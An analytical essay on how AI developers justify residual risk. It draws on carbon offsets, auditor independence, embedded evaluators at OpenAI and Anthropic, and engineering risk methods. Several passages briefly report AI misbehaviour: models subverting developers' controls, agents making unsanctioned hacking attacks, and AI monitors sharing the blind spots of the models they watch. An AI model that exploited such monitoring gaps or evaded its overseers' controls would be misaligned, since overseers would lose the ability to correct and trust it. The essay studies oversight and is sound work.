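Both the forcing argument and the risk compensation model predict that a company will stop, add safeguards and start again. In the risk compensation model, this is because a developer who holds back for lack of safety will go further once it has more. The pauses are also evidence of the restraint that the commenter on the forum post could not see. For at least a few weeks, OpenAI kept some of its training below what it had planned because of the danger, not because it lacked money or computing power. Better safeguards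 are most likely to lead to more capable models when danger is what limits training.

By contrast, Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is a sound reason to continue if the guardrails work. If they are weaker than Anthropic believes, it is making the damaging mistake in the model, where a developer takes larger risks because it overestimates its own safety. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods make that possibility hard to dismiss.

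### What the safeguards changed

The effect of a safeguard depends on what the company would have done without it. In the worked example, the new model with better safeguards has a residual risk of 0.10. If the company would otherwise have released the same model with its old safeguards, the risk would have been 0.50, so the new safeguards reduced it by 0.40. If the company would otherwise have kept the old model, the risk would have been 0.10 anyway, so the new safeguards didn't reduce it. In that second case, if the new safeguards were only 93% effective, they would have raised the risk from 0.10 to 0.35 by leading the company to release the new model.

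OpenAI's slowdown doesn't show which of these is closest to the truth, because too much happened at once. The company cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the results from Astra, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even a company with no framework might have stopped to repair its systems after such a break-in. Liu also quotes online sceptics who called the pause marketing, or suspected that AI companies would start blaming safety when a training run went badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the sceptics are right. But OpenAI's investors were already disappointed by its revenue growth, so a delay would have been an expensive way to get good publicity.

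Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's classifiers has a similar weakness. He saw the policy's effects from inside the company, which makes his testimony valuable, but he couldn't know what Anthropic would have done without it. Customers, new laws or an embarrassing jailbreak might have led the company to build the same classifiers, perhaps later.

Researchers could test whether safeguards lead developers to take larger risks by studying how a company's plans change when a safeguard works much better or worse than expected. Before learning how well a new safeguard works, the company could record the size of its next training run, the model's release date and who will have access. Researchers could then see whether the plan changed after the result, and compare it with the plan for another model that the result didn't affect, much as Harding and Rapson compared households that joined the offset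 programme with others that didn't. Simply comparing safeguards with capabilities would not help, because companies strengthen their safeguards when they expect more capable models, so both would rise together even if safeguards never encouraged anyone to take a risk.

A drop in the cost of monitoring would be one such opportunity. If a new technique unexpectedly cut OpenAI's monitoring overhead from roughly 20% to 5%, the company could spend the savings on closer monitoring or on larger training runs, and its budgets would show which it chose.

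An experiment could help separate compensation from licensing. Researchers would give people who make release decisions different versions of the same hypothetical proposal. One version would include a better filter against the model's main danger, and another would instead mention a large donation to unrelated safety research. If only the filter made people willing to approve a riskier model, that would point to compensation. If the donation did too, it would point to licensing. Answers about a hypothetical model might not match decisions with billions of dollars at stake, so the experiment could not replace the companies' own records.

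Even with good records, it would take years to get a reliable average, because only a few companies train the most advanced models and each makes a handful of major releases a year. A single memo could be useful much sooner if it was dated before the test results came in and stated what the company would do if the safeguard failed.

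## Can a benefit in one area pay for a risk in another?

Anthropic made the offset claim, that benefits elsewhere outweigh the risk that remains, in both its February and August 2026 Risk Reports.

### What goes on the scales

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which the company still listed as current in early December, requires each Risk Report to include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether and why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has not specified how to measure the benefits or how far they should exceed the risks. It requires a fuller analysis of the benefits only when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on rivals' models to justify going ahead, which is when it has a strong incentive to make the benefits look large.

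In February, Anthropic described three things it thinks it can do only as a leading developer. It can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as education and the life sciences. It can make safety practices cheap enough for a competitive company to use, which makes rivals and regulators more likely to adopt them. It can also tell the public and governments more credibly what its models can do. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, published methods for testing models, support for California's SB 53, and research tools that over 10,000 scientists had used in 28 days.

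Nobody can subtract the risks from the benefits here, because Anthropic listed the benefits as discounts, users and publications but described the risks in phrases such as "very low". It sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when choosing which dangers to study, but it did not compare any such estimate with the benefits.

The list could also lead to counting the same benefit twice. Anthropic's classifiers already lower the residual risk of its own models, so they count as a separate benefit only to the extent that other developers copy them. In February the company said it was counting only its own impact beyond that of the industry, which is the right approach, but it didn't estimate how much of the benefit another developer would have provided in its place.

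Being a leading developer also has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that rivals may copy its models or learn from leaks, and that its commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. It wasn't sure whether faster progress is harmful overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low risk ratings but still concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test".

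The company expected the benefits to become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. By August it had raised three of its four published ratings. The test still had the same result, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
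| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later corrected to low) | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Cost-benefit test | Pass | Pass |

Both verdicts could be right, because the benefits may have grown as well, or may have far exceeded the risks all along. Anthropic acknowledged in August that the balance could shift as its models improve, but readers can't tell how much further the risks would have to rise to outweigh the benefits. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the company's list, which by August included its refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He sees both sides of the argument, but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about it.

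In a filing, Anthropic similarly presented its planned share sale to investors as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In the same filing, the company warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

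Project Glasswing, the first benefit on the August list, is a good test because the danger and the benefit are both in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. *The Deferral Trap*, published by CPPPE at the University of Maryland, explains that Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could get ahead before less careful developers had equally capable models.

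Defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). That is the number of flaws found, and finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* research page links to a public dashboard on the disclosure of flaws and to a service that looks for flaws in open-source projects at their maintainers' request. To judge how much Glasswing has reduced the danger, outsiders need to know how many of the flaws maintainers have fixed, and how quickly.

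Defenders need to fix flaws quickly because their head start is short. AISI estimated that open models match leading closed ones at hacking after four to seven months. A maintainer who receives 300 reports and can fix ten a week needs about seven months to get through them. By then, attackers may have a model that can find any flaws that remain. Counting flaws as a benefit when they are found, before they are fixed, gives credit too early.

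Fixes don't reach everyone either. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, which puts people who haven't installed it in more danger. In Barry and Cullity's river example, Meg uses an extractor to clean the water she pollutes, while Greg pollutes one river and cleans another. A bank that updates its software promptly is like someone downstream of Meg, but a small hospital running old software is like someone downstream of Greg's pollution.

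Glasswing also exposes a gap in how Anthropic weighs benefits against risks. The company counts help for defenders as a benefit, but hacking is not among the four dangers it rates. Its misalignment rating covers some attacks that models carry out on their own initiative, but not the harm done by criminals who use the models. Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave hacking out, even if it is less likely than a pathogen to cause a catastrophe by itself. A fair assessment would include both the flaws that defenders fixed and the attacks that the same abilities made easier.

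### Like for like

Suppose Glasswing works very well and the risk from hacking falls. Could Anthropic then accept a higher risk from biological weapons? Conservation authorities face a similar question when a builder destroys one habitat and offers to create another. They often require a like-for-like replacement, meaning the same type of habitat as the one lost.

England's biodiversity net gain rules require many developers to raise an official score for wildlife habitats by at least 10%, through improvements on the site or elsewhere. The score reflects each habitat's size, condition and distinctiveness, but the rules also restrict which habitats can replace which. A developer who destroys a reedbed generally has to replace it with reedbed, though a common habitat may be replaced with a more distinctive one.

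The rule exists because a single score leaves too much out. Reeds shelter birds that can't live in a pine plantation, however large it is. If only points mattered, developers would create whichever habitat earned points most cheaply, and rare habitats could vanish while the total score went up. AI risks are more like habitats than tons of carbon dioxide, because one can't simply be swapped for another.

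AI companies already follow something like this rule when they set safeguards. OpenAI requires protections in each category where a model reaches its High threshold, so good cyber safeguards can't make up for weak biological ones. Anthropic also assesses each danger separately, and considers different kinds of harm and benefit together only at the end, in the risk-benefit determination.

A hypothetical calculation shows how fragile that last step is. Suppose a model's help with cyber defence saves the world $10 billion a year, but the model also raises the annual chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people from 0.10% to 0.11%. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the harm is also $10 billion, so the two cancel out. If the chance rises to 0.20% instead, the harm is $100 billion. Either case could be described as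 "low" risk, and no company can estimate the probability of a pandemic well enough to tell them apart.

Even an accurate calculation would leave out whether the harm can be reversed. A company can often recover from a hacking attack, but deaths from a pandemic are permanent. The exchange would also distort incentives. Customers pay for better computer security and complain about biological filters, so an AI developer allowed to trade one for the other would have a reason to keep improving security and loosen the filters.

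Some exchanges should be allowed. Governments already compare unlike risks when they divide a budget between hospitals and flood defences. A model that makes pandemics more likely might also reduce their harm by helping scientists develop vaccines faster. One compromise would be to follow the English rule, which lets a developer replace a common habitat with a more distinctive one but not the reverse. By analogy, a large reduction in pandemic risk might justify somewhat more hacking, but less hacking would not justify a higher pandemic risk.

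### Cancelling a harm or moving it

Even when a benefit is large enough and of the right kind, philosophers disagree about whether helping one person can make it acceptable to harm another. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson use the example of Hiroki, who drops a brick above Gemma's foot, to distinguish four kinds of offset. The table pairs each kind with a parallel from AI.

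| Kind of offset | What Hiroki does | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents the harm | Catches the brick | A classifier blocks a request for help with a weapon |
| Compensates the victim | Pays Gemma's hospital bill | A company pays for damage its agents did to someone's servers |
| Prevents similar harm to other people | Donates to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | A company helps other firms fix their software |
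| Gives other people a different benefit | Donates to UNICEF | A company points to the diseases its model helps cure |

John and colleagues argue that, on most moral theories, only preventing the harm can make the original act permissible. One of their examples of prevention is a filter on a factory's own smokestack, the analogy used earlier for a model's safeguards.

John and colleagues' main counterexample is "Arsonist's Indulgence". Marvin, who enjoys arson, burns down a house with a family of six inside, then gives enough money to fire safety in poor countries to prevent at least as many deaths. He has still done wrong, and they think a passenger who offsets a flight is in a similar position. Because weather is chaotic, emitting carbon in one place and removing it in another leads to different storms decades later than if neither had happened, and those storms kill different people.

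Barry and Cullity used their bag of numbered balls to argue that changing who suffers may be acceptable if it makes nobody more likely to suffer. John and colleagues reply with the case of a mercenary who fires into a crowd, then throws the crowd a bulletproof vest that lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. She still seems to act wrongly, but her intention may explain much of that reaction, since she is trying to kill people and the passenger isn't.

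They also argue that if a donation can excuse one wrong, a slightly larger donation should excuse a slightly worse wrong. Enough of these small steps lead to Marvin's case, so anyone who accepts the first exchange must either accept the last or name a sharp point at which offsetting stops working.

The philosopher Luke Elson defends carbon offsetting by arguing that shifting harm from some people to others is not unjust if the total doesn't rise. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, answers his arguments. Elson thinks it matters that nobody can know who the new victims will be, but Mintz-Woo replies that this only makes it impossible to compensate them. Elson also sees nothing special about the world in which a person refrains from emitting, while Mintz-Woo thinks refraining is the natural default, just as keeping one's money is the default for someone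 who can't decide whether to buy a lottery ticket.

Elson also objects that almost everything people do changes the weather a little, so a ban on shifting harm would forbid almost everything. Mintz-Woo answers with a more moderate rule, under which shifting harm can be acceptable if it reduces the total harm, but not if it only keeps the total the same. On timing, Elson points out that not flying also takes a while to affect emissions. Mintz-Woo replies that trees take decades to absorb the carbon, which is usually much longer.

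Mintz-Woo's rule is the most useful of these for AI because it allows a company to impose some risk but requires a clear net reduction in harm. A company that prevents only as much harm as it causes would fail. Timing also counts against AI companies, because a model can do harm from the day of its release, while safety research or a new medicine may take years to help anyone.

Anthropic's best reply is that the good it does depends on building powerful models. John and colleagues discuss a similar exception, in which someone can do good only by first doing harm. They doubt that this counts as offsetting and would call it choosing the lesser evil. That argument could still justify a release, but it covers only benefits that require a frontier company. Anthropic could, for example, support a safety law without training another model.

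### An engineer's donation

The same reasoning applies to people who work at AI companies. An engineer who improves a model's capabilities might donate part of her salary to safety research and consider the added risk offset. John and colleagues mention that some people already try to offset eating meat by donating to charities that improve the lives of farm animals.

To set a price, the engineer needs two estimates. Suppose her work raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100 million, and $1 billion of safety research lowers it by one in 1,000. Each dollar then lowers the chance by one in a trillion, so the price is:

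$10,000 = (1 / 100,000,000) ÷ (1 / 1,000,000,000,000)

That looks affordable, but the price would be $1 million if her work is ten times as dangerous as she thinks and the research is a tenth as effective. She could easily make both errors, and nobody could show her afterwards which figure was right.

Apart from any licensing effect on the engineer, the safety research her donation funds may also make it easier for her employer to release a more capable model. But if she resigned, the company might replace her with someone equally skilled who donates nothing. In that case her work adds little risk, and the donation may do more good than her job does harm.

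If she could afford to donate without this job, John and colleagues would say that the donation doesn't excuse the work, since she could do the good without the harm. Her position is stronger if only an AI company would pay her enough to give that much. But even then, only the money she gives away counts in favor of taking the job.

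## Who can be trusted to check the claims?

AI companies make most of the risk estimates discussed so far, and they can release more products when the estimates come out low. Outside reviewers could correct for that incentive, but heavily over-credited projects have passed the outside audits that carbon markets have required for about twenty years.

### Ninety-five approved projects

Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and the law professor Cary Coglianese investigated whether a few careless auditors were to blame for over-credited carbon offsets. They took 95 projects that peer-reviewed research or Verra, the largest registry, had already found to be seriously over-credited. The projects involved protecting forests, growing rice with less methane or distributing cookstoves. Accredited auditors had approved them all, over 305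 audits. Of the 33 auditors then registered with Verra, 21 had worked on at least one of the projects, according to REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, which reprints the researchers' replies to their critics. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports the same result as 64% of the auditors still active in December 2024.

The problem therefore went well beyond one or two rogue firms. But the study can't show how often auditors fail, because the researchers deliberately chose bad projects. An auditor that had approved one bad project and hundreds of good ones would count the same as one that had approved only bad projects.

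In a 2025 *Science* editorial, *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese call the market's reliance on auditors "misplaced" because developers choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that rejected most of a project's credits would struggle to find another client.

Auditors may also favour their clients without realising it, which psychologists call self-serving bias. In an interview for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Giles described experiments in which auditors imagined working for the seller in a made-up deal and leaned towards the seller's view, although they had nothing to gain. In another experiment, researchers tried to make financial auditors more careful by having them explain their reasoning to a small panel, but the bias got worse. The bias is strongest where the evidence leaves room for judgement,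 as when an auditor must decide whether a forest would have survived without a carbon project. It could also affect a reviewer deciding whether an AI company has made a "strong argument" that its model is safe.

Verra replied that its system was rigorous, that it supervised its auditors and that it was introducing better methods. It complained that the critics relied on research that seemed to start from its conclusion. The auditors' trade association accused Giles and Coglianese of selective sampling. It added that auditors check only whether a project follows the registry's rules, and that the registry is responsible for the credits.

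The complaint about sampling is weak, because Giles and Coglianese had said that the projects in their sample were not representative. The association's other argument is stronger. If a registry's rules allow an inflated baseline, an honest auditor will confirm that the project followed the rules, and changing who pays the auditor won't help. But the rules also leave many judgements to the developer and the auditor. Four auditors approved the Kariba forest project, which received as many as 30 times the credits it deserved.

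Neither side could name similar projects whose auditors answered to someone other than the developer. Without that comparison, the study can't show how much of the over-crediting came from the way developers hire auditors.

### What happened when the factory stopped choosing

The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan made that comparison for air and water pollution, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, the researchers moved about half of 473 factories to a new system.

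Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians made unannounced visits to some of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

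A simple calculation suggests why the changes worked well together. Let F be the future business an auditor gains by pleasing a client, b the chance that someone repeats the measurement, and L what the auditor loses if caught. A false report pays when:

F > b × L

If F is $5,000 and b is 20%, honesty pays only if the auditor stands to lose more than $25,000. Random assignment and a fixed fee bring F close to zero, so even a small penalty is enough. But the experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

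A technician in Gujarat could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. A second team could likewise repeat some AI measurements, such as the share of test attacks that get past a filter, but nobody can check a baseline this way.

### Reviewers move in

Until recently, AI companies mostly gave outside reviewers documents to read or models to test. In autumn 2026, they began letting some reviewers work inside the companies. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six can use Anthropic's internal tools, and the company supplied them with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

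In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR intends to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and to test its monitors again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

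The table compares these arrangements with ordinary carbon auditing and the Gujarat reform.

| | Carbon auditing | Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | The developer, from the registry's list | Random assignment | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | The developer | A central pool, at a fixed rate | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
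| What the reviewer sees | Project records and sites | The factory's actual emissions | Internal data, tools and staff | An agreed set of models, tests and records |
| Who can redact or delay | Failed audits can stay private | The auditor reports to the regulator | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
| What a bad finding does | Blocks the credits | Lets the regulator penalise the factory | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic, but OpenAI's board can delay a release |

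Carbon auditors have more formal power than METR or Transluce, because a project can't receive credits without an auditor's approval. But auditors rarely refuse approval, because they lose clients when they do. METR has no such veto, but it has publicly criticised the companies it reviews.

For example, METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report. The first covered the report as METR originally received it, and the second covered the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR told readers to refer to the first. If it had published only the second, readers would have learned less about how weak Anthropic's original argument was.

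Access to private documents has also revealed information that the public version left out. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling in the pace of progress.

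### Who picks the reviewer, and what the reviewer stands to lose

Anthropic says in its policy that it will work towards regular, public outside reviews of its Risk Reports. It requires a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a public version leaves out that much.

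The company itself decides whether the first condition is met. METR thought it plausible that the July models had passed the early-warning mark, but Anthropic had concluded that they hadn't, so the policy didn't require a review. To its credit, Anthropic asked METR for one anyway, but a company under more pressure could skip the review and still follow the policy.

The trust can request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, regardless of how capable the models are, and Anthropic has promised to honor such a request. The trust must also approve the reviewer, so management can't choose alone. But the review can be private, so the public might never see a bad result.

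Reviewers under this policy must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the work, and their superiors, can't be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The policy doesn't rule out friendships or a shared building, although the experiments Giles described suggest that much weaker ties can affect judgement.

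Money is less of a problem for METR than for a carbon auditor. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. In the formula above, F is therefore mainly the value of future access, because an evaluator that offends a company might lose the internal data that makes its work useful.

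That pressure is weaker when an evaluator works with several companies. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing access to one of them would hurt but wouldn't end its work. Evaluators with commercial ambitions or fewer partners may find it harder to be blunt. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

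Relying on unpaid evaluators also limits how much they can do. For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Gyges considers METR's staff too small for the job, and covering every leading developer year-round would take far more people.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. That could solve the staffing problem, but it means Anthropic is helping to fund the industry that will evaluate it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in their trusting the technology.

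Transparency International U.S. wants carbon markets to assign auditors at random from a qualified pool, as in Gujarat. This could work in AI if developers paid into a common fund and an independent body chose the evaluator. But few organisations have the necessary skills, and a random draw from such a small pool would often pick a reviewer without expertise in the relevant danger.

Repeat checks would be easier to introduce. OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different focus, which broadens the assessment but leaves nobody to repeat another's measurements. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. For instance, one team could measure how often a filter fails, and another could repeat a random fifth of the tests without seeing the first team's results.

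### Black ink

Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic. But the company can require METR to remove confidential information. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

How much a company redacts depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger of misaligned agents inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment.

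Anthropic had reason to worry about helping its rivals, and publishing data on how a company speeds up its research might increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the same data would help the public decide whether the company had crossed its threshold. Without that data, readers had to trust METR, so its independence mattered most for the parts of its work that were hardest to check.

The agreement gave METR some protection by letting it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers can at least see how much is missing, which they couldn't do if a company could remove material without disclosing it.

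When a review is compulsory, Anthropic's policy requires the company to give the reviewer a copy of its report with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer must say publicly whether the company's reasons for withholding material from the public version are sound. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

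OpenAI's terms are more restrictive in several ways. Sam Altman pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to employees'. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected tests and records. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different promise, which companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

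The most important restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one of them. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was used only internally. If Transluce had found a warning sign in that model under these terms, it could have told OpenAI and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive an unredacted report, but it couldn't have told Hugging Face or the public.

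Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it could also keep an important warning out of Apollo's reports if, for example, an engineer described an alert that colleagues had ignored and no written record of it survived.

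Apollo Research can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These rights give OpenAI a reason to grant reasonable requests, since a long list of refusals would look bad.

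### Government testers

Government institutes avoid some of these conflicts because they don't depend on AI companies for money and have their own staff. The UK's AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it access that ordinary customers don't get: prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately.

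AISI has since published results that the companies can't have welcomed, including its finding on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. But it needs a company's cooperation to see prototypes and internal documents, so F in the formula isn't zero for a government tester either. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or to use their models for defence, may also want to avoid a public dispute with them.

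Testers can make mistakes too, as AISI did when it gave agents open internet access during its hacking tests. A second institute, such as CAISI in the United States, could check some of AISI's measurements, and the two have already tested models together.

### After a bad review

In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could penalise the worst factories. The METR arrangement gives nobody outside Anthropic comparable power. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them with bank supervisors. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

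That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but the evaluators can still be useful. If METR reported that a model was dangerous, or that Anthropic had withdrawn its access, employees, customers and governments would know. How much they would do is uncertain. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if developers give evaluators' findings little weight in their decisions.

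At OpenAI, a bad finding could at least delay a release. The company said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, had the authority to hold back a model until safety concerns were dealt with. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee. But the committee doesn't have to act on Transluce's findings, and the public may not learn what it decided about an internal model.

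Anthropic's formal review comes too late to inform the original decision. Management approves a Risk Report before it reaches the board and the trust. The outside reviewer receives it within a week of that and has 30 days to comment, so a critical review could arrive more than five weeks after the decision. METR's voluntary review of the August report's section on automated research appeared on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after Anthropic published the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's and may require this later, but even then the chief executive would have the final say in most cases.

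## What should a developer have to prove before a safeguard counts?

Even a fully independent reviewer needs a standard to check a claim against. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" and OpenAI for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk, but both tests are too vague to serve as that standard. Other dangerous industries have spent decades working out when a safety measure deserves credit, and how much.

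### Credit at a fuel depot

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England. The vapour exploded, wrecking the site and damaging nearby buildings. Afterwards a joint task group from industry and government recommended that depots check their defences with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method chemical companies had developed in the 1990s.

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) applies LOPA to a similar tank. Staff fill it 50 times a year, and about once in 200 times they open the valves to the wrong tank, which may already be full. With no protection, that mistake could cause an overflow every four years. The analyst multiplies this frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails. An alarm that fails one time in ten would reduce the frequency to one overflow in 40 years,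 and adding an automatic shut-off that fails one time in a hundred would reduce it to one in 4,000. The analyst then adds up the results for every way the tank could overflow and compares the total with a target.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPA* sets out three conditions that a layer must meet to receive this credit. The layer must be effective, meaning that it prevents the accident when it works as designed. It must be independent of whatever started the accident and of the other layers. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check it. The consultancy Primatech adds that a safeguard may qualify against one hazard and not another.

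The alarm in the example takes its reading from the gauge that staff use to fill the tank. If the gauge sticks, staff don't know the tank is full and the alarm stays silent, so the alarm deserves no credit against that failure. Even against other failures, analysts may not assume it works more than nine times in ten, because the gauge doesn't meet the standard for safety equipment. A company that uses an AI model to monitor another copy of the same model has a similar problem. If the model doesn't recognise a request as dangerous, the monitor may not either.

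Companies don't always follow these rules well. After Buncefield, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, collected 15 LOPA studies from fuel depots. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. Most used some data that were unsuitable or very uncertain. Some split a human task into steps and treated mistakes at each step as independent, which can make an accident look much less likely than it is. Only one tested how changing an assumption affected its result. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, auditability gets even less attention, and analysts often don't consider it until someone has to do the audit, which may never happen.

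But the reviewers could find these mistakes because each study had to list its layers and give each a number. Nobody could review an AI company's rating of "somewhat low" in the same way.

### Small increases at a nuclear plant

AI companies are in a position closer to that of a nuclear plant owner who wants to make a change that adds some risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes one way to justify such a change in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The owner estimates the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core and how much the change would increase it.

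| Added chance of core damage, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, even without a figure for the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. The NRC also expects the decision to account for the cumulative effect of earlier changes, which guards against the "boiling frog" problem described earlier.

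The owner of a nuclear plant may also combine changes that add risk with changes that reduce it, which is the closest nuclear regulation comes to an offset. The owner has to calculate the effect of each risky change separately. The combined changes should not raise the risk from any type of accident that is already significant, or create a significant new one. The owner also should not accept a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. One good reason is that engineers know much more about tubes than about rare earthquakes, so the owner would be accepting a definite increase in risk for a doubtful reduction.

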